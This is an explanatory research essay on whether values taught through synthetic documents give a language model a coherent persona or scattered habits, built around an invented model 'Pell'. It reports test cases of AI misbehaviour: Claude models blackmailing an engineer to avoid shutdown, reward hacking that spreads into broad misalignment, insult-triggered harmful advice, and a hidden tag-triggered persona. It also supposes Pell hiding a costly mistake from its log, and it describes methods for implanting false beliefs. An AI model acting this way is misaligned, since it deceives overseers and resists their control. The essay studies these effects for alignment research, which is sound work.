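# Do values learned indirectly from synthetic data form a coherent persona or scattered dispositions?

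## Learning values from synthetic text, and two ways it can turn out

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models, and their developers want them to have certain values, such as honesty or care for the user. The obvious way to teach a value is to train the model on many examples of an assistant acting on it. Developers now also train models on machine-written text about a character who has the value, sometimes without any examples of the assistant acting on it. It is an open question whether a model learns a single character from such text, from which further behaviour follows, or a number of separate habits that are related only because they came from the same documents.

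### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model receives the opening of a document (a book, a news article, a forum thread) and learns to predict how it continues. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that good prediction requires a model of the people in the text. For example, a story might be about a man whose former colleague wants his recommendation for a job that he wants too. To continue the story, the model has to represent what the man wants and what he will probably do about it. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text in almost any voice.

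Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised finetuning, the developer supplies dialogues between a user and an assistant, and the model learns to reproduce the assistant's side. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader (a person, another model, or an automatic test) scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

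Midtraining comes between pretraining and posttraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and describes it as a phase of training on more specialised data, mixed with general text, that typically runs longer than finetuning and shorter than pretraining. Midtraining is usually meant to improve skills, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long inputs. Alignment researchers have also used it to teach values.

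### Synthetic data and its uses

Synthetic data is training text that a model wrote. To teach values with it, a developer can start from a constitution or model spec, a document that sets out how the model should behave and why. Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, distinguishes the two. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used its 2022 constitution in training, as a list of principles by which the model criticised and revised its own outputs. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the finished model is meant to behave, so that outsiders can see where a model departs from it. Lambert thinks the two approaches are converging. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is a long prose document, and Axios (2026), in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, reported that it is meant to train Claude to reason about values in situations that nobody anticipated.

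A generator model can write thousands of other documents from one like that. Training on such texts is called synthetic document finetuning (SDF) when they imitate pretraining material rather than chats. The documents in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, for example, include papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries.

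Developers teach values indirectly mostly because nobody can write enough examples of good behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran into this problem. The safety training of its Claude 4 models consisted largely of ordinary chat. In fictional tests where the model worked on its own with software tools, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on scenarios close to the test lowered the measured rate of bad behaviour, but the model did no better on separate audits that the training had not targeted. The researchers thought this training had treated the symptom without fixing the underlying problem.

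Documents also seem well suited to teaching a model a new constitution. The constitution is partly new knowledge, and a model gets most of its knowledge of the world from documents, while chat teaches it how to use that knowledge. Kutasov and colleagues rewrote sets of documents as questions and answers and trained separate models on each version. The models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it, though the gap was much smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers say they do not fully understand the advantage. They use fiction in particular partly because a narrator can report what a character considered before acting, which a chat reply may leave out.

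### Direct and indirect teaching

In direct teaching, the assistant itself produces the desired behaviour during training, either in a demonstration the model learns to copy or in a response that earns a reward. What the model learns this way can generalise broadly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded OpenAI models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and report improvements well outside the training domains.

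Indirect teaching tries to instill values without demonstrating them. The simplest version trains the model on articles that describe its character. Developers often combine this with direct teaching, which makes it hard to tell which method worked. In Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its traits and then on chats that demonstrated them. They credit the chat stage with instilling the traits robustly.

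Text can also imply a value without ascribing it to anyone. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) generated 2,500 documents in which approaches that considered animal welfare repeatedly produced better results, but no document told the reader to care about animals. *Story Imprinting* (2026) used stories about a human helper whose fingers settle happily on the keyboard, or stall in mid-air, when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet. The helper never mentions a preference and gives good advice either way. After finetuning on 4,000 of the happy stories, an assistant built on the model Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 66% of the time, compared with 43% after stories with neutral narration and 16% after the unhappy stories.

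The researchers then offered a choice between logic puzzles and requests for comforting books or films, neither of which the stories contained. The happy stories raised the rate of choosing logic puzzles from the neutral figure of 36% to 61%, while the unhappy stories lowered it only to 32%. This suggests that the liking spread to related tasks but the dislike did so only slightly.

In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait by training on unrelated text from a "teacher" model that has it. In one example from Zhao and Zhong (2026), *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, a teacher is told that its favourite colour is emerald and then writes lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers becomes more likely to name emerald as its favourite, but the increase is larger for green. In 678 of 900 evaluations across colours, animals and other categories, some other answer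 gained more than the teacher's own. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found a similar effect with paraphrases of ordinary sentences. A student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, and it rose even when the sentences expressed dislike of that animal.

It is doubtful that this matters much outside the laboratory. A cluster of greens is far less than a character, and the experimental setup was narrow. Zhao and Zhong gave teacher and student the same starting model and trained every student with LoRA, a finetuning method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the whole effect to that method in its title.

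### One invented model, two outcomes

Suppose a developer wants a model called Pell to be frugal, candid and patient, and trains it on several thousand articles about Pell. In one, Pell talks a man out of buying a new washing machine when a cheap part would fix the old one. In another, it tells a novelist that her middle chapters drag. In a third, it explains fractions to a child for the fifth time. The developer then gives the model a short round of general chat training that doesn't cover any of these traits or situations.

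The developer then gives Pell a kind of work the articles never covered. Pell runs a small firm's data processing overnight, on rented computers, with nobody watching. At two in the morning, it finds that a mistake it made earlier in the evening has used up a third of the budget, and no one else knows.

If the articles gave Pell a coherent persona, we can make a decent guess at what happens next. Pell stops the waste, reports the mistake and its cost, and reruns the job at a sensible pace without renting extra machines to catch up. No article dealt with rented computers, but this is how someone frugal, candid and patient would handle them. We could even guess at traits the articles neither describe nor demonstrate. For example, Pell would probably not flatter a customer to win an order.

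If the articles instead left scattered dispositions, Pell has separate learned tendencies, each with its own cues, and having one is little evidence of having another. Pell suggests repairs when discussing household appliances and is blunt about manuscripts, but the overnight job contains neither cue. Pell will then do whatever its other training inclines it to do, which may be sensible, or may be to rent twice as many computers and leave the mistake out of the log. Even if Pell reports the mistake, the developer learns almost nothing about how it will treat the money.

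A habit can also be broad without being part of a persona. Pell might economise everywhere, on rented computers as readily as on washing machines, and still hide its errors. Its frugality would then have generalised to a new situation, but its candour would not. Evidence for a persona therefore has to show that the traits generalise to new situations and that they do so together.

### What counts as a persona

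Here, a persona is a set of traits and values that persists across situations, so that persona and situation together predict behaviour. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), the source of this rule, gives the example of a person who writes formally at work and casually to friends. The persona is the same in both settings because the way it responds to each one stays the same. The paper does require values to be consistent across settings. Pell may be curt with a programmer and gentle with a child, provided it is candid with both.

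Let *s* be the situation, *b* the behaviour and *c* the character. A model has a coherent persona if, for a single *c*, P(*b* | *s*, *c*) predicts its behaviour well across many different situations. Observing the model in some of these situations then narrows down *c*, which improves predictions for the others. If the model has scattered dispositions, no such *c* exists, and an observer has to estimate P(*b* | *s*) separately for each kind of situation.

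The rule needs to limit the length of *c*. Without a limit, *c* could list every habit with its cue, and such a list would predict behaviour very well but be a persona in name only. The idea of a persona is meaningful only when a short description (frugal, candid, patient) predicts many actions.

Most real cases presumably fall somewhere between a single persona and a collection of separate habits. A model could have several personas, each consistent within its own context. *Story Imprinting* gives a small example, in which a model was trained on 4,000 stories about helpful characters and 4,000 about dismissive ones. In half of each set, someone tells the character not to do something, and the character responds by talking about bees if helpful or crows if dismissive. (A second version of the data swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn.) The ordinary assistant showed the helpful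 characters' quirk in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. When a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, made the assistant dismissive, the dismissive characters' quirk became the more frequent one.

The model had evidently learned both quirks, and the character it was playing determined which one appeared. Pell could similarly be thrifty and truthful in chat but hasty and extravagant on overnight jobs. Anyone who knew which character was active could still predict Pell's behaviour, but a developer who had tested it only in chat would not know that the second character existed.

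### Why the difference matters

Developers cannot test every situation that a deployed model will meet. A coherent persona helps them predict how the model will behave in some of the situations they have not tested. Marks and colleagues, who hold that an assistant is a character the model learned to simulate in pretraining, give an example. If Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests, developers can predict that it will also not want to be retrained to comply with them. This prediction is useful even to a developer who does not want Claude to have the second preference.

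Coherence spreads bad traits in the same way. In emergent misalignment, finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples produces broadly harmful behaviour. For example, models finetuned to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests also expressed a desire to harm humans. Marks and colleagues favour the interpretation that the training made a malicious character more probable, and that the character's other malicious traits came with it.

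If a model has learned only scattered dispositions, a good result on one test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed. But they found that it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training.

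Rare triggers make testing harder still. Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* finetuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories. In 100 of them, a helper responds to an insult by slipping harmful advice into the conversation. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. A tester who stays polite will miss this behavior, whether it is an isolated habit triggered by insults or the conduct of a helpful character who takes revenge when insulted.

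Asking a model about its values is an unreliable way to check what it has learned. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as acceptable behaviour. They hoped that a model that later learned to cheat would then not take cheating as a sign of general bad character. After this training, the models described reward hacking favourably, so a developer who interviewed them would have had good reason to think it had worked. But when reinforcement learning taught them to reward hack, they still became broadly misaligned. Framing the cheating as acceptable during reinforcement learning prevented this. The experiment covers only the scales that Jose and Stastny tried.

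## Why a few traits might lead a model to a whole character

The articles about Pell covered a washing machine, a novel and a lesson on fractions. The developer hopes the model will infer the rest of Pell's character from these, including how Pell behaves on an overnight job. There is a reasonable argument that it could, based on how models learn to predict text.

### The persona selection model

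Marks and colleagues call their version of the argument the persona selection model. It builds on the point that a model has to represent the people in a text to predict it well, and on the fact that people's traits are correlated. If irritable people are more often blunt, for example, then irritation in one paragraph of a forum post helps predict the next, even when the subject changes.

By the end of pretraining, the model has in effect learned a probability distribution over characters, including many possible versions of the assistant, some helpful, others rude or manipulative. Post-training then changes the probabilities. Training on a response *y* to an input *x* raises the probability of characters likely to answer *x* with *y* and lowers that of characters likely to answer differently. To predict what an example will do, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would say *y*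 in response to *x*. They expect the assistant to become more like that character in general, including on subjects the example did not touch.

Marks and colleagues illustrate how a few traits might lead a model to a whole character with a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, who finetuned a model to use archaic names for birds. The model also began to claim that the United States has 38 states. The training data was about birds, but people who used those names mostly lived in the nineteenth century, when there were fewer states. Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment in the same way, except that the model takes on a malicious character instead of a nineteenth-century one.

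The argument applies to documents as well as chats, because a statement about the assistant is evidence of its character, just as the assistant's own replies are. If this is right, training a model on an article that describes Pell as frugal should have some of the same effect as training it on a demonstration in which Pell is frugal.

Marks and colleagues credit these ideas to others. In 2022, Andreas argued that language models can infer the properties of the agent behind a text and use them to predict the next word. The same year, the pseudonymous writer janus described models as simulators of characters. Marks and colleagues also credit later work by Hubinger, Shanahan, Byrnes, nostalgebraist and others.

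In the persona selection model, post-training leaves a distribution over possible assistants, and the conversation so far narrows it further. Marks and colleagues state that their model does not imply a single persona that stays the same across contexts. For example, if a prompt contains a long series of exchanges in which the assistant complies with harmful requests, that is overwhelming evidence that the assistant complies with everything, so the next reply may comply too. The persona selection model could therefore be correct even if Pell is one character in chat and another in a different setting. Whether Pell is coherent depends on how much of the probability ends up on one character, and whether a change of setting moves it.

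### A worked example

Suppose the pretraining text contains two kinds of assistant, conscientious and careless, and the model starts with equal probability on each. The conscientious kind shows each of Pell's traits with probability 0.9, and the careless kind with probability 0.2. Within each kind, the traits are independent of each other.

Before training on Pell, the probability that it will show a given trait, such as candour, is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Training then provides evidence that Pell is frugal. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Pell is the conscientious character rises to (0.5 × 0.9) / 0.55, or about 0.82. The probability of candour rises to 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 0.77, though the training contained nothing about candour. Evidence of a second trait, such as patience, raises the probability of candour to about 0.87.

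| Traits observed | Probability of the conscientious character | Probability of a trait not yet observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Each observed trait multiplies the odds of the conscientious character by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Further traits therefore raise the probability of an unseen trait by less and less, and it never exceeds 0.9. Contrary evidence has a larger effect, since the odds fall by a factor of eight (0.8/0.1) if Pell clearly lacks a trait. If Pell has one trait and lacks another, the probability of a third is 0.45, lower than before the training began.

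Suppose instead that 55% of assistants in the text are frugal and 55% are candid, but the frugal ones are just as likely to be candid as the others. Learning that Pell is frugal then doesn't change the probability that it is candid, which stays at 0.55 however many other traits the developer teaches.

### What the example assumes

A few traits can lead a model to a whole character only if the traits are correlated in its training text. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) tested this with very small models and fully controlled training data. The data consisted of arithmetic equations written by invented agents. Each operator had a true and a false meaning (addition and subtraction, for instance), and each agent had its own probability of using the true one. The model was trained on equations from three agents who used all four operators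 and four more who used only three of them. It was then tested on how it completed the second group's equations with the fourth operator.

In one version of the data, two of the three fully observed agents were truthful on nearly everything and the third on almost nothing. On the missing operator, the model then gave true answers for a partly observed agent that had been truthful so far and false answers for one that had been untruthful. In the other version, each of the three fully observed agents was truthful on only two operators, with little overlap, and the model's answers showed no clear pattern. It even gave false answers for the most truthful of the partly observed agents, because the fully observed agent most similar to it was untruthful on the missing operator.

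This experiment is close to Pell's situation, with operators in place of frugality, candour and patience. The model's task was much easier, though, because each equation had a label identifying the agent that wrote it, whereas a real model has to infer the writer from the text. Truthful people also do not agree on everything, as Joshi and colleagues point out.

Researchers found a similar effect in Alpaca, a full-sized chat model. They finetuned it on true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, then tested it on similar questions that the facts it had just learned didn't help answer. An automatic judge rated 74% of its answers truthful, up from 39% before finetuning. Finetuning on the same number of ordinary trivia questions lowered the figure to 24%, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain. Part of the gain might come from a shallow habit of answering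 "no", which is often correct because many of the test questions rest on a false premise.

The example also assumes that the pretraining text contains a suitable character. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts containing harmless facts about Hitler, such as his birthplace and favourite music, written as questions with first-person answers. After about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B was likely to identify itself as Hitler, and after 15 it almost always did. Its answers to unrelated questions also became much less benign. The change followed the S-shaped curve that results when each fact adds a similar amount to the log of the odds, as each trait does in the worked example. But up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or old bird names produced almost no change of persona. The researchers suggest that these lists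 don't match any familiar character.

This experiment used prompts, and the researchers accept that much of the effect is role-play, in which the model recognises that the user wants it to play a character and works out which one. It is less clear that training works by the same kind of inference. Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version of that idea, in which finetuning only changes how probable each character is, and consider it somewhat too strong for the evidence. The bird names are a reason for doubt, because they shifted the persona when Betley and colleagues finetuned a model on them but not when Berczi and colleagues put them in a prompt. Either the two processes differ, or finetuning presents the same evidence much more strongly.

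### Unusual combinations of values

Developers often want characters that hardly exist in human writing. Marks and colleagues list traits that an AI assistant might need but that rarely appear in fiction, such as comfort with being turned off and the ability to coordinate with many copies of itself. They recommend adding text about characters with such traits to the training data. They also see Claude's constitution partly as an attempt to create a new kind of character that post-training can draw out.

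Without such text, the training examples may favor different characters. Say the developer wants Pell to be frugal with computing time but generous with customers' refunds. If frugal characters in the pretraining text are mostly stingy about refunds too, each example of thrift makes the stingy character more likely and each example of generosity makes it less likely. The model could learn a new character with both traits. But it could also fit the data by playing a familiar stingy character on questions about computing and a familiar generous one on questions about refunds. Each would be consistent on its own subject, but the model would have no single character across subjects. We then couldn't predict which character it would play when asked about something else, such as travel expenses.

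Minder and colleagues worry that even ordinary post-training may produce a patchwork character. If the assistant is made of fragments from many speakers, it also inherits whatever those speakers valued, including things the developer never intended. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* suggests another possible cause. The people who rate a model's answers disagree, so their ratings give contradictory evidence about what the assistant is like. This could leave the model with a wider range of characters that come out in different contexts.

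A patchwork of personas can also make a bad trait hard to find. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that has learned two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. The developer trains the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn that Alice lies about the Olympics, or it could learn to switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever they come up. The system deceives the user either way, but in the second case neither character is dishonest.

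Berczi and colleagues deliberately produced such a division in GPT-4.1. They finetuned it to take on the Hitler persona only when a question carried a particular formatting tag, then added normal AI assistant answers to the prompt as contrary evidence. The rate at which the model identified as Hitler on tagged questions fell from 60% to zero when those answers also carried the tag, but rose to 72% when they didn't, so evidence about the ordinary assistant did not correct the hidden persona.

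### Habits without a character

A model may also learn from the articles about Pell without inferring any character. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of prediction error on the training examples, whether or not the result matches an explanation that a person would find natural. If every article about thrift involves a household appliance, the model can reduce the loss about as well by linking appliances to repair advice as by inferring that Pell is frugal. Rules like this, each tied to a particular cue, are easy to learn and would leave Pell with scattered dispositions.

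Such rules can still affect new situations, because a network represents similar inputs in similar ways. A rule learned on washing machines will probably apply to dishwashers and may apply a little to cars. The effect should then fade as situations become less like the training data. If the model had instead adopted a new character, similarity to the training data should matter much less.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found this kind of fading in models finetuned on harmful data. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt. The finetuned models' answers tended to be less harmful the farther away the prompt was, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The models showed almost no such relationship before finetuning.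 Distance also didn't matter when the researchers used a prompt to make a model act evil, so they reject the idea that finetuning switches the model to an evil persona.

Superficial features of the data matter too. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. *An Emergent Mirage (2026)* describes models that seemed to recover from harmful finetuning after only a few good examples. Much of this apparent recovery came from a difference in response length, and it no longer held once the researchers equalized the lengths.

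This is good evidence against a complete change of character, but weaker evidence against persona selection, in which the context helps determine which character appears. A prompt that resembles the harmful training data could make the harmful character more likely. The correlation may also look stronger than it would for individual prompts, since Li and colleagues report average scores for groups of up to 20, and averaging removes much of the noise.

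That flexibility is a problem for the persona selection model, because its defenders can make it fit many results after the fact. If finetuning on insecure code had left models benign, a defender could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm. A defender can fairly reply that the training examples insert flaws for no apparent reason, which looks more like malice than carelessness, and that the question is why the finetuned model became more malicious than the original. A convenient explanation would be even harder to invent for the bird names. Still, predictions made before an experiment would be more convincing than explanations made after it.

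### When a character is the cheaper solution

Berczi and colleagues describe learning as a competition between broad concepts, such as a whole persona, and narrow patches that each change one answer. A broad concept may be less probable at the start, but it can win if it accounts for many different observations.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model initially gives Pell's whole character a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each cue-bound rule a probability of 1 in 10, and that the character and the rules explain the training data equally well. If the articles cover two kinds of situation, the two rules together have a probability of 1 in 100, which makes them ten times as probable as the character. With three kinds of situation, the rules and the character are equally probable. With five, the probability of the rules falls to 1 in 100,000, and the character is a hundred times as probable.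 If Pell's mixture of values is so odd that its character starts at 1 in a million, the articles have to cover more than six kinds of situation before the character is more probable than the rules.

This comparison of probabilities is an analogy for gradient descent, with the initial probability standing in for how easily training can reach a solution from the model's existing weights. It suggests that developers should expect varied topics and formats to make a set of separate rules less likely, and a familiar character to be easier to reach than a strange one. Thousands of articles that all connect thrift with appliances do almost nothing to favor a whole character, because one rule covers them all.

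Training examples that lack the trait make a whole character less likely. If Pell behaves like a generic assistant throughout its later chat training, a frugal character fits those chats badly unless the model also learns that Pell is frugal only in certain contexts. Berczi and colleagues found a similar effect with examples in a prompt. When they mixed tagged facts about Hitler with an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI, the Hitler persona appeared mostly on tagged questions. When they tagged the ordinary answers instead, it appeared mostly on untagged questions.

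Marks and colleagues expect training to favour characters because pretraining has already built mechanisms for simulating them. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones to different uses across the vertebrates. These mechanisms also suit post-training, which consists mostly of conversations in which the assistant behaves as a plausible person might. Li and colleagues report some support for this view from Soligo and colleagues (2026), who argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. However, the argument is more persuasive about characters in general than about a single one, since a patchwork of familiar characters would reuse the same mechanisms.

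### Agency outside the persona

Even a perfectly coherent Pell might not account for everything the system does. Marks and colleagues consider several possibilities. At one extreme, the language model has goals of its own and merely plays the assistant. People often draw this as a shoggoth, a tentacled alien wearing a friendly mask, and fear that it could take the mask off in an unfamiliar situation. At the other extreme, the language model is like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no goals of its own, so all goals belong to the characters.

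The middle possibility is what they call a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to run. Suppose a developer trains a model to keep users engaged. The model might learn to estimate whether the user is getting bored and to switch personas if so. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas cared about it. A router is a particular problem for a developer who relies on documents. The model could learn Pell's character perfectly from the articles, but a router shaped by rewards for fast work could still select a different persona for the overnight jobs.

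Other sources of trouble look more like ordinary characters. A second persona could play the assistant and distort the performance for its own purposes. Or the model could be continuing a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt without planning to.

There is little evidence on which of these is right. In one experiment, Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model finish it. In the example they give, the model chose the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model mostly gave the two sides about equal probability. The assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's. A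 shoggoth with preferences of its own would explain this, but so would an operating system in which the assistant's traits leak into other text. Marks and colleagues do not think their observations do much to settle the question.

### The objection from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters to imitate. Networks that started with random weights and trained without human games have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. As developers put more of this training into language models, there is less reason to expect the models to resemble anyone in the pretraining text. Some critics add that a character drawn from human writing should have roughly human abilities. On this view, something other than that character would have to produce the behaviour of a system far more capable than any person, and its developer could learn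 little from asking what the character would do.

Marks and colleagues accept part of this. They expect that post-training on a massive scale would create more room for agency that belongs to no persona. Personas might also be poorly suited to very unfamiliar training settings, such as controlling machinery in hundreds of factories at once. But they do not think that new abilities alone turn the assistant into something other than a character. For example, no one in the pretraining text knew how to use Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the model learned it in post-training. They interpret this as the model learning that the assistant is a character who knows the format.

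They also note that pretraining text now contains a great deal about earlier AI assistants, so later models have a more suitable character to build on. Their impression, which they do not present as a measurement, is that thinking in terms of personas did not become less useful for predicting what models do, even though developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025. The research they cite on whether post-training teaches models much that is new is mixed. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models finetuned on hard chess puzzles seem to acquire new abilities.

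The reply is convincing about abilities, but a developer who has trained Pell on documents has more reason to worry about its values. Knowing how to call a tool is compatible with almost any character. A reward for finishing jobs quickly and with a clean log is harder to reconcile with candour if Pell can earn it by leaving out its mistakes. Reinforcement learning could do damage by making Pell's idea of candour much less demanding, even if Pell remained recognisable.

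## How synthetic data gives a model a disposition nobody demonstrated

Rewards can reduce Pell's candour only if the articles first gave it some. Whether the articles do so depends partly on how the developer produces them. Several research groups have published broadly similar procedures for this.

### From a description to a training set

The developer starts with a description of the character. Google DeepMind's researchers suspect that this description needs more than a list of traits, and should explain how to weigh the traits against each other and when to set them aside. In their failed early attempts, the generator model worked from a short list and forced traits into conversations where they didn't belong. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used a similar procedure to implant false facts, starting with several paragraphs about a world in which the fact is true, including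 its background and consequences.

Next, the developer splits the description into parts, perhaps one per trait, and the generator invents situations in which each trait would make a difference. For Pell's frugality, these might include a school trip and a software subscription that nobody uses. The generator picks a type of document for each situation and plans the text before writing it. Google DeepMind's plans specify the trait, what the model does because of it, and how a reader would learn the reason, for example from someone in the document who quotes the model's explanation. *Alignment midtraining for animals* used a simpler method, filling in a template at random from lists of 50 institutions, 40 subject areas, eight document types and seven styles of reasoning.

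A model then criticises each draft and rewrites it, ideally from scratch. Google DeepMind advises developers with limited budgets to save their best model for this stage, because a good critic can fix a bad draft. Its own critics checked for documents that praised Gemini in corporate language, and for stories in which a character is annoyed with Gemini and then realises Gemini was right. Further filters remove unrealistic texts and near-duplicates.

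Finally, the model trains on the documents by predicting the next word, as in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and began each synthetic one with a short marker. Without these precautions, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact when asked about something else.

The choice of model to write the synthetic documents can matter as much as the procedure. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, training on documents written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced a score of 46.7% on the animal-welfare test, compared with 38.4% for documents by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for documents by Grok-4-Fast, all written from identical templates. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

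### Acting on statements met only in training

The articles describe Pell, and the developer wants Pell to act as described. This requires out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses information from training that isn't in the prompt. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues tested this with seven invented chatbots. They finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", with no examples of Pangolin's answers. They then prompted it to answer English questions as Pangolin and checked whether it replied in German.

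After training on 300 copies of each description, accuracy across the seven chatbots was at most 6%, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise. Training on 300 paraphrases of each description instead raised accuracy to 17%. The task was harder when the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, because the model had to combine two documents. The best model then reached 9% accuracy. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions when asked, but acting on them was harder and depended more on model size.

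A model also has to recognise that a description applies to itself. Berglund and colleagues compare this to Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could know all about Pell without treating Pell as itself. *Alignment midtraining for animals* suggests that it helps to link a value to AI explicitly. Some of its documents recommended concern for animals without mentioning AI, while others claimed that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop such concern. The documents that mentioned AI made the model noticeably more compassionate.

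Berglund and colleagues also found that a description can affect what a model learns later from rewards. They trained LLaMA-7B to write film reviews, with a small reward for positive reviews and a much larger one for writing in German. A model trained on descriptions of Pangolin, a chatbot that answers in German, soon did so 88% of the time, whereas a model trained without them never found the larger reward. Afterwards, the first model also tended to use German when the prompt named other chatbots, so the habit was no longer specific to Pangolin.

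A model can infer a fact that no single document states. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, finetuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between an unnamed "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model could then often identify the city as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. It couldn't do this when the distances were given in a prompt, but the prompts held at most 200 examples and the researchers made no special effort to improve them. Similarly, the old bird names changed a model's persona through finetuning but not through a prompt. Even with finetuning, the results in *Connecting the Dots* were unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complicated facts.

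These experiments used models that are now very old. Slocum and colleagues got much stronger results from a full set of documents and the newer Llama 3.3 70B. In one case, they taught it that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The finetuned model used the higher temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and the belief affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Most implanted facts also survived several rounds of argument with another model. Training on paraphrases of the original description generalised less well than training on varied documents.

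Facts that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A model might similarly act on an implausible claim about the assistant's character in one setting and reject it in another.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack without demonstrating it. This training could make reward hacking either more or less common, though they describe the work as preliminary.

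### Recall and conduct in Gemini 3 Flash

Google DeepMind tested whether this approach could give a frontier model, Gemini 3 Flash, good values. The researchers adapted model spec midtraining, in which a model learns from documents about its intended character before chat finetuning, and drew on the pipeline of Kutasov and colleagues. The documents included emails, blog posts, research papers and Reddit threads about a Gemini that had the desired traits. For the chat stage, the researchers instructed Gemini 3.1 Pro to show a trait without exaggerating it or referring to the document. They removed that instruction before training, so Flash saw only the user's request and the answer.

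The chats were single exchanges in which a user asked for difficult advice. The researchers chose four tests that were out of distribution, meaning different in kind from these examples. In the first, Gemini played a therapist while another model, playing a client, tried over several turns to get it to confirm a delusion. The second gave Gemini software tools and a strong incentive to break a rule to meet a target. In the third, Gemini had access to emails and faced a conflict over its goals or a threat to its autonomy, and the researchers checked for harmful actions such as leaking information. In the fourth, an auditor model had five turns to provoke a violation of one trait, and on each turn it could press harder, ease off or change its approach.

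Finetuning on the synthetic chats improved the results on all four tests, with gains the researchers call mild to significant. Midtraining on the documents improved most of them, and the gains from the two methods were often additive. General abilities stayed about the same. Because the chats demonstrate the trait, their gains show only that a demonstrated trait can carry over to a considerably different setting. The smaller and less consistent gains from midtraining are more relevant to whether a model can acquire a trait nobody demonstrated.

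The researchers also tested recall with questions such as "What are three important values?" and scored each point by how well it matched the list of traits. Midtraining raised these scores much more than chat finetuning did. But the early midtrained models improved at recalling the traits before they could reliably show them in conversation. For example, an early version of Pell might list frugality among its values and still rent twice as many computers as it needs. Berglund and colleagues had found the same gap between reciting a description and acting on it.

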